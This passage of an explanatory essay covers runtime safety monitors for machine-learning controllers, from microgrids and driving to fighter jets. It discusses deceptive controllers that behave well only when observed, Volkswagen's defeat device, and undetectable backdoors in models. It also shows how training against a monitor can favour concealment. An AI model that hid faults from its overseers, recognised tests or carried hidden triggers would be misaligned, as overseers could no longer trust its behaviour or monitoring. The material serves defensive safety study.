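False alarms are easier to tolerate when the response is mild. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that estimates how well a car's road-sign reader will perform in the current conditions. The car drives normally if the expected accuracy is above 70%, limits its top speed if it is between 40% and 70%, and stops or hands over to a person if it is below 40%. A false alarm in the middle range only delays the trip. However, the monitor is itself a neural network, trained on images with artificial haze and blur, so it can also meet conditions it was not trained for.

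## What can a monitor detect if the controller is deceptive?

The failures described so far are accidents, and their causes, such as snow, arise regardless of what the monitor can detect. A deceptive controller, however, might misbehave exactly when the monitor is weakest. A controller is deceptive here if its behaviour under observation misleads people about what it does, or will do, at other times. It need not have intentions of its own, because its maker may have built in the deception.

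What a monitor can detect depends on what the controller does:

- *It issues hostile commands.* The monitor can block them, whatever lies behind them.
- *It causes harm that the safety rule does not mention.* The monitor never reacts.
- *It behaves well until some condition arises.* Until then, the monitor has nothing to detect.

### Hostile commands

The worst-case guarantee already covers hostile commands, as long as its assumptions hold. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) tested such a design on a simulated microgrid, a small power grid that can run disconnected from the main one. A neural network controlled the voltage from the solar panels. The safety rule required one component of that voltage to stay within 3% of 480 volts, and the fallback was a conventional voltage controller that the researchers had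 proved safe. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the monitor checked whether the neural network's proposed command could put the microgrid in an unrecoverable state.

The researchers first replaced the network with a crude controller that kept raising the voltage. On average, the monitor switched to the fallback controller at 492.1 volts, about three control periods before the voltage would have passed the 494.4-volt limit.

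The researchers then attacked the trained networks by searching for slightly altered starting states from which a network would issue an unrecoverable command. The search used 100,000 starting states for each of three grid layouts and found 8, 6 and 5 such altered states. The networks broke the voltage rule from all 19 when they ran alone. The supervisor prevented every violation and then returned control to the network, on average within about 0.06 seconds.

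The networks had earlier run from 100 ordinary starting states without triggering the monitor. Damare and colleagues reasonably concluded that the networks were well trained, but those runs did not reveal the weak points that the attack found. Nineteen cases are little evidence by themselves, so the main evidence is the proof, which does not yet account for noise or other uncertainty in how the grid behaves.

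A false assumption in the proof is more dangerous when the controller is hostile. Suppose that for 1% of the driving time, the road is more slippery than a car's monitor assumes. A faulty controller that issues dangerous commands at random will issue about 1% of them during that time, but a hostile controller that could recognise a slippery road could issue all of them then.

### Harm that the rule does not mention

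The microgrid's safety rule concerns one voltage. A controller that held this voltage 2.9% too low all year would obey the rule. Damare and colleagues say their method could enforce other rules too, but someone has to think of them and write them down.

A controller can cause harm that its monitor doesn't check for without hiding anything. People are misled only if they take the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well. In the United States, Volkswagen sold hundreds of thousands of diesel cars that polluted far more than the law allowed. A supervisor that guarded against collisions would have had no reason to intervene. The authorities checked pollution only in tests, which the cars' software could detect.

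### The car that recognised its test

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016 had software that turned the emission controls fully on only during official tests. US law calls such software a *defeat device*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog.

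Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* why recognising a test was easy. The car stands on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place, and follows a prescribed sequence of speeds. The main American test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Regulators publish every detail so that anyone can repeat the test fairly, but this also lets a manufacturer write software that detects those details. Volkswagen's software used the steering wheel position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the EPA notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

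Volkswagen had a reason to switch the controls off. Reducing nitrogen oxides in a diesel engine tends to produce more soot, which clogs a filter in the exhaust. Contag and colleagues cite a legal complaint in which New York's attorney general alleged that the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the rules required 120,000.

*EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) describes the two usual programmes for checking cars already on the road, one run by manufacturers and one by EPA, which tested a few dozen vehicles a year. Neither indicated a problem, although as early as 1973 EPA had accused Volkswagen of using defeat devices.

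Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the cars by measuring their exhaust on the road. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. In the laboratory, these two cars had emitted about half and a little over a third of the limit. The third car met the limit except on a hilly rural route. Thompson and colleagues did not name the cars, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that the two worst were Volkswagens.

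The road tests showed that the cars emitted too much, but not why. Volkswagen at first blamed a software problem that a recall would fix, according to Yacobucci. EPA formally accused the company in September 2015, 16 months after the university's report. Regulators could have acted on the measurements alone, since a car that emits 20 times the limit is breaking it whatever the reason.

A single road test might not have exposed the defeat device. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, one of the Volkswagens averaged six times the emissions limit, but it met the limit on some flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h, and inspectors who measured only there would have passed it. If a defeat device recognises 90% of the conditions in which inspectors might measure, ten measurements in independently chosen conditions have a 65% chance of exposing it and twenty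 have an 88% chance, but repeating a test that the device always recognises will never expose it.

EPA added screening for defeat devices to its inspections within days of the accusation, and California's air regulator, CARB, announced new test procedures for diesel cars. A runtime monitor could go further by measuring emissions all the time. If every car had carried an exhaust sensor that the engine's computer could not influence, the computer would have had no separate test to recognise.

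Contag and colleagues looked for the deception in the engine software itself. Their program searched 926 versions and found a potential defeat device in 406. The search worked because they already knew what Volkswagen's device looked like, partly from technical documents that car enthusiasts had traded online. Inspecting a neural network is harder, and in some cases it provably cannot succeed.

### Triggers that no efficient test can find

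Volkswagen's cars behaved well during the test but badly in ordinary driving, so a few unusual measurements could expose them. A model with a hidden trigger, or *backdoor*, is harder to catch because it behaves normally on almost every input and misbehaves only on a few that somebody has prepared. Inspectors who vary their tests at random will almost certainly never try one of these.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount. The bank tests the model on ordinary applications and finds it accurate.

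They proved two theorems about what the bank could discover with *efficient* tests, meaning tests whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

- *The bank can only submit applications and read the answers.* A dishonest company can then plant a trigger in any model so that no efficient test will find even one application on which the altered model and the original differ. This assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on the same assumption.
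- *The bank can also read the training data and every number in the model.* For certain simple networks with one hidden layer, no efficient test can tell a model with a trigger from an honest one. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are too hard to solve efficiently.

In the second case, the company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used at the start. The bank could therefore verify every training step and still receive a model with a trigger, unless it also controlled those numbers.

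Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that in the lattice-based version of this construction, an outsider without the key can efficiently find alterations that work better than the company's, so the trigger gives the company no special power even though it is undetectable.

Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a trigger without this weakness for a class of deep networks. The key holder can change any input considerably while keeping the output almost the same, and under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody else can do this efficiently. Honest and dishonest training produce nearly the same distribution of models, so even a monitor with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell which kind of training produced a given model. An exhaustive search could find two very different inputs with almost the same output,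 but honestly trained networks of this kind also have such pairs, so finding one would be little evidence of tampering. The result requires a first layer of fixed random numbers and later layers that roughly preserve distances, and many practical networks lack these features.

Triggers planted through training data are easier to recover. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who has a secret rule for what counts as a trigger and teaches it to the model only through the labels on training examples. If the model can learn this rule, anyone with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it either. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With an easy secret rule, the attacker's and defender's success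 rose together. With a hard one, both stayed at chance.

The defender still needs examples of inputs that set off the trigger, perhaps from a past incident. The theorem also does not apply to attackers who write the trigger directly into the model or tamper with the random numbers, as in the bank example.

Despite these results, a monitor can still block a dangerous command once a trigger has fired. If a hidden trigger made a car's network accelerate towards a wall, the supervisor would brake as it would for any other cause. The bank can't rely on a similar check, because no law of physics determines which loans it should have approved.

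### Removing a trigger without finding it

The 2022 paper called for defences that do not depend on detection, and two of its authors helped develop some. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares these defences to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The starting point is a technique from the 1980s for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of the answer, and is wrong on a random 15% of questions. To add 17 and 25, we pick a random number, say 40. We ask the program for 17 + 40, which is 57, and for 25 − 40, which is 85 modulo 100. Then we ask it for 57 + 85, which gives 42, the right answer. All three replies will be correct about 61% of the time, so if we repeat this with different random numbers and take the most common result,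 we will almost always be right. This works even if somebody deliberately planted a wrong answer to 17 + 25, because we would hardly ever ask the program that question.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to models that predict a number. If the true answers are close to a linear function of the inputs, the defender can estimate the answer for a suspicious input without trusting the model's own answer for it. The defender picks two random points on a line through that input, queries the model at both, and extrapolates to the suspicious input. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median. This works because each point on its own looks like an ordinary input, and a model that passes a simple accuracy test must be accurate on most ordinary inputs.

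The basic method magnifies errors. With ten input variables, guaranteeing a credit score to within 10 points requires a model accurate to within 0.05 points on nearly all ordinary applications. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this magnification when the noise in the true data is benign. They also have related methods for polynomials and for some yes-or-no questions, such as those a small decision tree can answer.

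Like Simplex, these defences make behaviour safe without establishing whether anything was wrong with the model. Both need reliable knowledge from outside the model. Simplex uses the machine's laws of motion, and these defences use the simple form of the correct answers. Goldwasser and colleagues know of no general condition that determines when such a defence is possible. It is hard to see what simple form the correct answers would take for a network that drives through a city.

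### Optimising a controller against its monitor

Engineers might use a monitor's alarms to improve the controller, either by discarding versions that trigger them or by penalising alarms during training. This usually removes some bad behaviour, but the monitor misses the bad behaviour that remains.

Suppose a team has 1,000 candidate controllers, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor detects 95 of the harmful ones and raises false alarms about 45 of the harmless ones. If the team discards every candidate that causes an alarm, 860 remain, of which 5 are harmful. This reduces the harmful share from 10% to about 0.6%. But the monitor cannot detect the 5 harmful ones that remain, so the absence of later alarms is no evidence that the chosen controller is harmless.

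The result is much worse if harmful behaviour improves performance. Suppose the harmful controllers complete their trips faster because they skip something time-consuming. A team that picks the fastest of the 860 survivors will pick one of the five harmful ones. Training can have the same effect, since it repeatedly adjusts a network towards a higher score. If concealing a fault earns a higher score than correcting it, training will tend to favour concealment, even though nobody intended it.

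Damare and colleagues trained their microgrid networks against the monitor. A network lost 1,000 points for proposing a command that would trigger a takeover and gained 100 for bringing the voltage close to its target. After each attack that caused a takeover, the system trained the network further while the fallback controller was in charge. When the fallback controller kept control for longer, the retrained networks became safe from all the hostile starting states the researchers had found, but with the shortest takeovers, some of these attacks still worked.

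Training against the monitor was reasonable in this case because, within the simulated model, the monitor's check covered every way of breaking the voltage rule. A network could therefore avoid the penalty only by keeping the grid recoverable. With a learned monitor that missed 5% of hazards, the network could also have avoided the penalty by causing the hazards that the monitor missed. Even with the microgrid's monitor, training did not discourage harms other than a bad voltage.

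Volkswagen faced a similar choice. Its cars could pass the laboratory test by running clean all the time or only during the test, and the second option avoided the drawbacks of full emission control. The university's road measurements were informative because the company had not designed the software to pass them. Likewise, a team that trains a controller against one monitor can keep a separate check that it doesn't use for training or for choosing between versions. But if the team keeps revising the controller until it passes that check too, the check gradually loses its value as independent evidence.

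## How much reliability does a verified monitor add?

Suppose a controller fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and tests show that its monitor misses one dangerous situation in 1,000. If the monitor does as well in the situations where this controller fails as it did in the tests, we can multiply the two figures and expect one missed hazard in 100 million hours. Often the monitor does worse, because the conditions that make the controller fail can also make the monitor fail.

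### Why failure rates do not multiply

Suppose a car has two separate programs that can each stop it in an emergency, and each fails in one emergency in 1,000. All the failures happen in fog, which is present in 1% of emergencies, and each program fails in one foggy emergency in ten. Even if the programs fail independently within the fog, both fail in one foggy emergency in 100, or one emergency in 10,000 overall. Multiplying the two overall rates gives one in a million, which is a hundred times too low.

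In general, the probability that both programs fail is

*p*₁*p*₂ + the covariance of their difficulties.

The covariance measures how much the situations that are hard for one program are also hard for the other. In the fog example it is about 99 in a million, so it accounts for nearly all of the risk. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reviews experiments showing that engineers cannot assume that separately developed programs fail independently. A second program usually still helps, as it does in the fog example, but engineers rarely know the covariance, so they can't calculate how much it helps.

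### A monitor that may be perfect

One of the two authors had encountered this problem in the early 1990s, during the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system ran about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code was free of faults, so the system was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor has to shut down). The backup system was hard-wired and far simpler, and it might have had no design faults.

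Littlewood and Rushby therefore estimate the probability that the simple part can *ever* fail, rather than how often it fails. They call a monitor *perfect* if it will never miss a hazard, however long it runs. The probability of imperfection is the share of monitors with at least one flaw that could cause a miss, among all the monitors that comparable teams might have built for the same task with the same methods.

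Let *f* be the rate at which the controller fails dangerously, and *p* the probability that the monitor is imperfect.

1. A missed hazard requires the controller to fail and the monitor not to detect it.
2. Only an imperfect monitor can fail to detect it. The rate of missed hazards is therefore no higher than the rate at which the controller fails *and* the monitor is imperfect. This is pessimistic, because it treats an imperfect monitor as if it missed everything.
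3. Whether the monitor is perfect does not change from hour to hour. A flaw somewhere in the monitor does not make the controller more likely to fail in the next hour, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

The result is

rate of missed hazards ≤ *f* × *p*.

This argument still holds in fog. Fog may make an imperfect monitor more likely to miss a hazard, but step 2 already covers the worst case for such a monitor, and fog cannot make a perfect monitor imperfect.

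A hostile controller invalidates step 3 of the argument. If the controller searches for flaws in the monitor and causes harm only when it finds one, its failures depend on whether the monitor is imperfect, so a low failure rate in testing gives no extra protection. The only remaining protection is that harm requires an imperfect monitor. If *p* is one in 1,000, the probability that the controller ever gets harm past the monitor could be as high as one in 1,000, which is a much weaker guarantee than one missed hazard in 100 million hours. The same applies to a controller that somebody has accidentally optimised against the monitor.

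### Shared faults

A controller and its monitor may use the same sensor, power supply or operating system, and one fault there can defeat both. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *M* for the rate of missed hazards from such common-cause failures:

rate of missed hazards ≤ *M* + *f* × *p*.

In this bound, *f* no longer includes the shared faults. Suppose *f* is 10⁻⁵ per hour, *p* is 10⁻³ and *M* is 10⁻⁷ per hour. Adding *M* to the product of *f* and *p*, which is 10⁻⁸, gives a bound of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one missed hazard in nine million hours. Without a monitor, the controller and the shared faults would cause about one dangerous failure in 99,000 hours. The monitor therefore makes the system at least 90 times safer, but most of the remaining risk comes from the shared faults.

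| Change to the example | Bound on missed hazards per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Monitor 1,000 times less likely to be imperfect | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Controller fails a tenth as often | 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Shared faults a tenth as frequent | 0.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

A separate sensor would do more for this system than any amount of further work on the monitor's code.

The bound is still about 110 times higher than the aviation benchmark of one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Rushby explain that benchmark using a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten critical systems, and each system could fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 possible catastrophic failures. Each must occur less than about once in a billion hours for the expected number over the fleet's lifetime to stay below one.

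The formula's main attraction is that it makes testing feasible. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour, engineers need about 300,000 hours without a failure, which such a fleet flies in a year. For 10⁻⁹ they would need three billion hours, which would take the same fleet 10,000 years. The formula lets them test the controller to the first standard and get the remaining reliability from the monitor, provided they can justify small values for *p* and *M*.

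Neither is easy to measure. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of *p* between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a well-verified component, but admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. British safety assessors often refuse to accept any claim below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for a whole system, because they always have some doubt about its basic requirements.

Doubts about the two components can also be linked. If the controller fails in testing, engineers may suspect that its team misunderstood the task, and they may then doubt the monitor too if the same team wrote its rule. Littlewood and Rushby expect this link to be weak, since the monitor checks a simple safety rule and the controller follows long operational requirements. That seems reasonable if different people wrote the two, but less so if the same team wrote both.

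### False alarms

A missed hazard needs two things to go wrong, but a false alarm needs only one. Let *q* be the probability that the monitor is imperfect in the sense that it can raise false alarms, *g* the rate at which such an imperfect monitor raises them, and *M*′ the rate of false alarms from shared parts. Then

rate of false alarms ≤ *M*′ + *g* × *q*.

If *g* is 10⁻³ per hour, *q* is 10⁻³ and *M*′ is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times the bound on missed hazards. To compare the two, let *c* be the cost of a missed hazard and *k* the cost of a false alarm:

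risk per hour ≤ *c*(*M* + *fp*) + *k*(*M*′ + *gq*).

If a false alarm does a tenth as much harm as a missed hazard, the two parts of the sum are equal. If an unnecessary emergency stop is as dangerous as the hazard it was meant to prevent, false alarms make up about 90% of the remaining risk. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that *q* might then have to be as low as 10⁻⁶, unless tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise false alarms. A warning light that prompts a pilot to run through a checklist can be much less reliable.

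The formulas also leave out what happens after a correct alarm, because Littlewood and Rushby assume that some other system will respond adequately. In a Simplex design, that system is the fallback controller, so the formulas need a separate term for its failures.

### A perfect check of a poor indicator

Real monitoring rules are imperfect indicators of danger, although the discussion so far has assumed a faultless one. Littlewood and Rushby warn that it is hardly worth demanding a high probability of perfection from a monitor if its rule is a poor indicator of the event that matters. They draw this lesson from an incident in which an A340's engines ran short of fuel and from American Airlines Flight 903, on which a monitor classified real motion as faulty data.

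Suppose the rule in the example reveals only 90% of the controller's dangerous failures. The monitor then misses the other 10% even if its code is flawless, and the bound rises tenfold to 1.11 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the monitor were certain to be perfect, the bound would fall to 1.10 × 10⁻⁶. If instead the rule revealed 99% of the failures, the bound would fall to 2.1 × 10⁻⁷.

Littlewood and Rushby call this quality *fidelity* and distinguish it from perfection, which a monitor either has or lacks. A rule may be a good indicator in one situation and a bad one in another, so fidelity is a kind of reliability, and engineers have to measure it over the situations that actually occur.

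Littlewood and Rushby also advise against taking the monitor's rule from the controller's own software requirements. Critical software usually meets its written requirements, and the faults are often in the requirements. Suppose a car's network must start braking within 0.2 seconds of detecting a pedestrian. A network that never detects the pedestrian hasn't broken this requirement, so a monitor checking the requirement would not intervene. A monitor that measured the distance to whatever was ahead would brake. They recommend taking rules from the *safety case*, the structured argument engineers write to show that the whole system is safe.

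### Is perfection too strong a claim?

Testing alone cannot show that a monitor is perfect, because one that passes a million tests may still fail once in 100 million. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) report a result from their earlier work. If an assessor commits to only a few prior beliefs about a program, then in the worst case even an infinite series of successful tests does not increase confidence that the program is perfect.

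They respond by claiming slightly less than perfection. They call a component *quasi-perfect* if its probability of failing on a demand is below some very small number *ε*. For example, a reactor's protection system might face two demands a year for 50 years. If *ε* is 10⁻⁴, a quasi-perfect system has at least a 99% chance of handling all 100 demands without failing, so in practice it would be hard to tell from a perfect one.

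Zhao and colleagues proved a bound for systems like Sizewell B's, in which either of two components can shut the reactor down. If the complex component fails on a demand with probability *a*, and *p* is now the probability that the simple one is not quasi-perfect, then

probability that both fail ≤ *ε*(1 − *p*) + *a* × *p*.

Setting *ε* to zero gives the earlier result. The new first term allows for the possibility that a quasi-perfect component fails on exactly the demands where the complex one does, and it can easily dominate the bound. With *a* at 10⁻³ and *p* at 10⁻², true perfection would give a bound of 10⁻⁵, but an *ε* of 10⁻⁴ raises it to about 10⁻⁴. With an *ε* of 10⁻⁷, the bound is almost back to 10⁻⁵. Engineers therefore must choose *ε* to suit the reliability they want from the whole system, and "unlikely to fail in its lifetime" may not be strict enough.

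Tests can support a claim that a program is quasi-perfect, but not that it is perfect. Zhao and colleagues took illustrative starting beliefs from an old experiment in which 6 of 27 programs written for the same task never failed in testing. They set *ε* at one in a million. After 100,000 failure-free tests, their upper limit on the probability that a program was not quasi-perfect fell only from 78% to 74%, but after ten million it fell to 0.014%. A program that fails slightly more than once in a million demands would probably pass the shorter series, but almost never the longer one. Ten million realistic tests may be possible in simulation, but they are hardly possible on a real reactor.

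Confident estimates of *a* and *p* are also much less useful without some limit on how wrong they could be. In one example, an assessor is 95% confident that *a* is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that *p* is below 10⁻². With *ε* at 10⁻⁷, the assessor can be at least 90% confident that the system's failure probability is below 2 × 10⁻⁷. But the bound on the *average* failure probability is about 5%, because the system might be certain to fail if the assessor is wrong. If the assessor is also sure that *a* cannot exceed 10⁻³ and *p* cannot exceed 0.1, the bound on the average falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

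Unlike a perfect monitor, a quasi-perfect one may not stay quasi-perfect after engineers replace the controller. Its failure probability is an average over the situations it meets, and a new controller will get into different ones.

### When a better controller makes a car less safe

Suppose a car's controller would cause 10 crashes over some distance, and the monitor prevents 90% of them, leaving 1. After more training, the controller has learned to avoid the easy dangers and would cause only 4 crashes over the same distance. But these crashes are harder to prevent, and the monitor stops only 50% of them, leaving 2, so the car is less safe even though its controller is better.

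Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in a driving simulator. They saved a neural network at five stages of training and used each version as a controller. The monitor was a program with no learned parts. It used a laser scanner to track objects, estimated how fast the car was approaching them, and braked if the car came too close to stop in time.

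Each controller drove 2,400 simulated trips from 150 starting points, with four levels of traffic at each point and four random variations at each level. The researchers first recorded every trip without the monitor, then replayed it with the monitor running. During the replay, they let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash and counted any earlier alert as a false alarm. This let them measure *coverage*, the share of the controller's crashes that the monitor prevented.

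The second and fifth controllers make the clearest comparison. Crashes are per kilometre.

| Traffic | Second controller alone | Coverage | With monitor | Fifth controller alone | Coverage | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 73% | 0.130 | 0.32 | 54% | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |
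| Twice both | 0.74 | 74% | 0.192 | 0.55 | 60% | 0.220 |

The fifth controller was much safer than the second by itself, but with the monitor it crashed more often at every level of traffic, though the difference in normal traffic is too small to mean much. With twice the vehicles, the fifth controller crashed 26% less often than the second without the monitor and 18% more often with it. If engineers had measured the monitor's coverage with the second controller and assumed it would be the same for the fifth, they would have underestimated the fifth's crash rate with the monitor by 39%.

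Training did help over the whole period. Both later versions clearly improved on the first controller, which in normal traffic crashed about 0.95 times per kilometre alone and 0.23 times with the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen, not that it is common. Their cars crashed every few kilometres, far more often than any real product. In the replay method, the monitor could also prevent crashes but never cause them, although sudden braking can get a real car hit from behind.

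This is consistent with Littlewood and Rushby's formula, which gives credit only for the chance that a monitor is perfect. This monitor was certainly imperfect, so *p* is 1, and the formula shows only that missed hazards are no more frequent than the controller's own failures. To claim anything better for an imperfect monitor, engineers need to know its coverage, which depends on both the monitor and the controller.

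High coverage is especially sensitive to such changes. If coverage falls from 99.9% to 99.8%, the monitor misses twice as many crashes, and the controller would have to halve its failures to compensate. Engineers can therefore keep the proof of the monitor when they retrain the controller, but they have to measure the coverage again. This applies even to a supervisor with a proven recoverable set, because its coverage is complete only while the assumptions of the proof hold. A new controller might, for example, drive more often on wet roads where those assumptions fail.

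### How simple must a monitor be now?

Engineers have kept monitors simple largely because verification was so expensive, but that is changing quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. By comparison, the stopping-distance formula for the car needs perhaps a few dozen instructions.

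As with proof-carrying code, nobody has to trust the AI that writes such a proof, because a separate program checks it. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that this checker is small and itself verified, so the division of labour is much like that in Simplex.

A verifiable monitor no longer has to be tiny, but people still have to state correctly what it should do. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines describing the required properties and the processor's behaviour. Checking the proof does not show whether those 26,000 lines state the right properties or describe the real processor accurately. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier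 to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions.

In the formulas above, easier proof mainly reduces *p* and *q*, the probabilities that the monitor is imperfect, but not to zero, since the specification may be wrong. In the worked example, a thousandfold reduction in *p* lowered the rate of missed hazards by only 9%. Proof can also remove part of the shared-fault term *M*, such as bugs in a shared operating system, but it cannot stop a shared sensor from icing over.

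Proof does not improve a rule that is a poor indicator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees for the 123 libraries cover crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled computer. A program can meet that standard and still return a wrong answer. A car's monitor with the same guarantees could still apply a dry-road braking rule in the rain. Proof also does not establish the monitor's coverage, which engineers still have to measure again with each new controller.

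Proofs that take less work may therefore be most valuable if engineers use them to verify more capable monitors, instead of becoming more certain about simple ones. A larger monitor could apply more accurate rules by tracking several vehicles at once, or by simulating more of the machine's physics before it approves a command. It would still depend on its sensors, and a longer specification gives people more to get wrong. It would also be hard to verify a monitor that has to recognise pedestrians in camera images, because nobody has written a mathematical definition of a pedestrian for the proof to use.

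## What has happened with runtime monitors in aircraft and spacecraft?

The best-known success of runtime assurance in aviation is a system that stops fighter jets from flying into the ground. The complex controller is the human pilot, whose behavior also cannot be verified.

In May 2016, a student pilot over the Arizona desert passed out while turning his F-16 at nearly 9 *g* (nine times the force of gravity). As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. While he was unconscious, a recorded voice warned him to pull up and his instructor shouted over the radio. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the jet level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

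### How the F-16 avoids the ground

Like the F-16 safety filter described earlier, Auto GCAS decides when to act by simulating its fallback manoeuvre. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, describe how such systems work:

1. The computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started its recovery manoeuvre now. For the F-16, this is a roll to wings level followed by a 5 *g* pull-up, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by the jet's manufacturer.
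2. It compares the path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer.
3. If the path would enter the buffer, the computer flies the manoeuvre, then returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

A rough calculation shows how little time this leaves. If a jet pulls *n* times the force of gravity at a constant speed *v*, the height it loses while pulling out of a dive at angle *γ* is

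(*v*² / *g*) × ln[(*n* − cos *γ*) / (*n* − 1)],

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and ln is the natural logarithm. At 400 knots (206 metres per second), a 5 *g* pull-up from a 45-degree dive takes about 305 metres. But the jet is descending at 146 metres per second, so every second it spends rolling upright first adds nearly half as much again.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, report that the system's designers ranked three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the ground. The designers could have made the system better at preventing collisions by having it act earlier, but pilots can switch it off.

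To find out when a takeover would annoy pilots, the designers had them fly towards terrain and pull up at their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Earlier systems had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but these tests used the time left before impact. The system can act between the moment when a takeover no longer seems premature and the last moment when it would still work, an interval the designers called the *nuisance budget*.

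Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the lack of false alarms was their main reason for trusting the system. The pilots also liked two arrows on their display that move toward each other as a takeover approaches. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might use these arrows to fly closer to the ground, which would offset some of the safety the system adds.

### The record in service

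According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither page has a date, so the current total may be higher. The U.S. Air Force is still extending the system, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

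Some of these saves are unusually clear evidence that a supervisor prevented a crash. Popular Science describes two over Nevada in which the pilots had lost consciousness and the system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped complete it, but they are unlikely to have recovered in time by themselves.

The saves don't show what share of crashes the system prevents, because they leave out any crashes that it failed to prevent. The laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, but Lyons and colleagues describe 98% as a design goal, set with reference to past accidents. The U.S. Air Force reports that the fallback manoeuvre, an automatic pull-up, was performed 1,670 times in 103 test flights without a failure. If those were independent trials in realistic conditions,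 we could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 0.2%.

Official accounts give no rate of nuisance activations in service. The closest figure comes from an anecdote in Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, by a pilot whose test squadron had three such activations in 1,000 flying hours. He also mentions many early complaints about strafing, when pilots deliberately dive towards the ground.

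### The same idea in a light aircraft

Small private aircraft could benefit even more. Hook and colleagues estimate that avoiding collisions with the ground could save nearly 100 lives a year in American general aviation, which covers most private and training flights. In their report, published by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), they test a NASA system adapted for a Cessna 172, a common four-seat aircraft.

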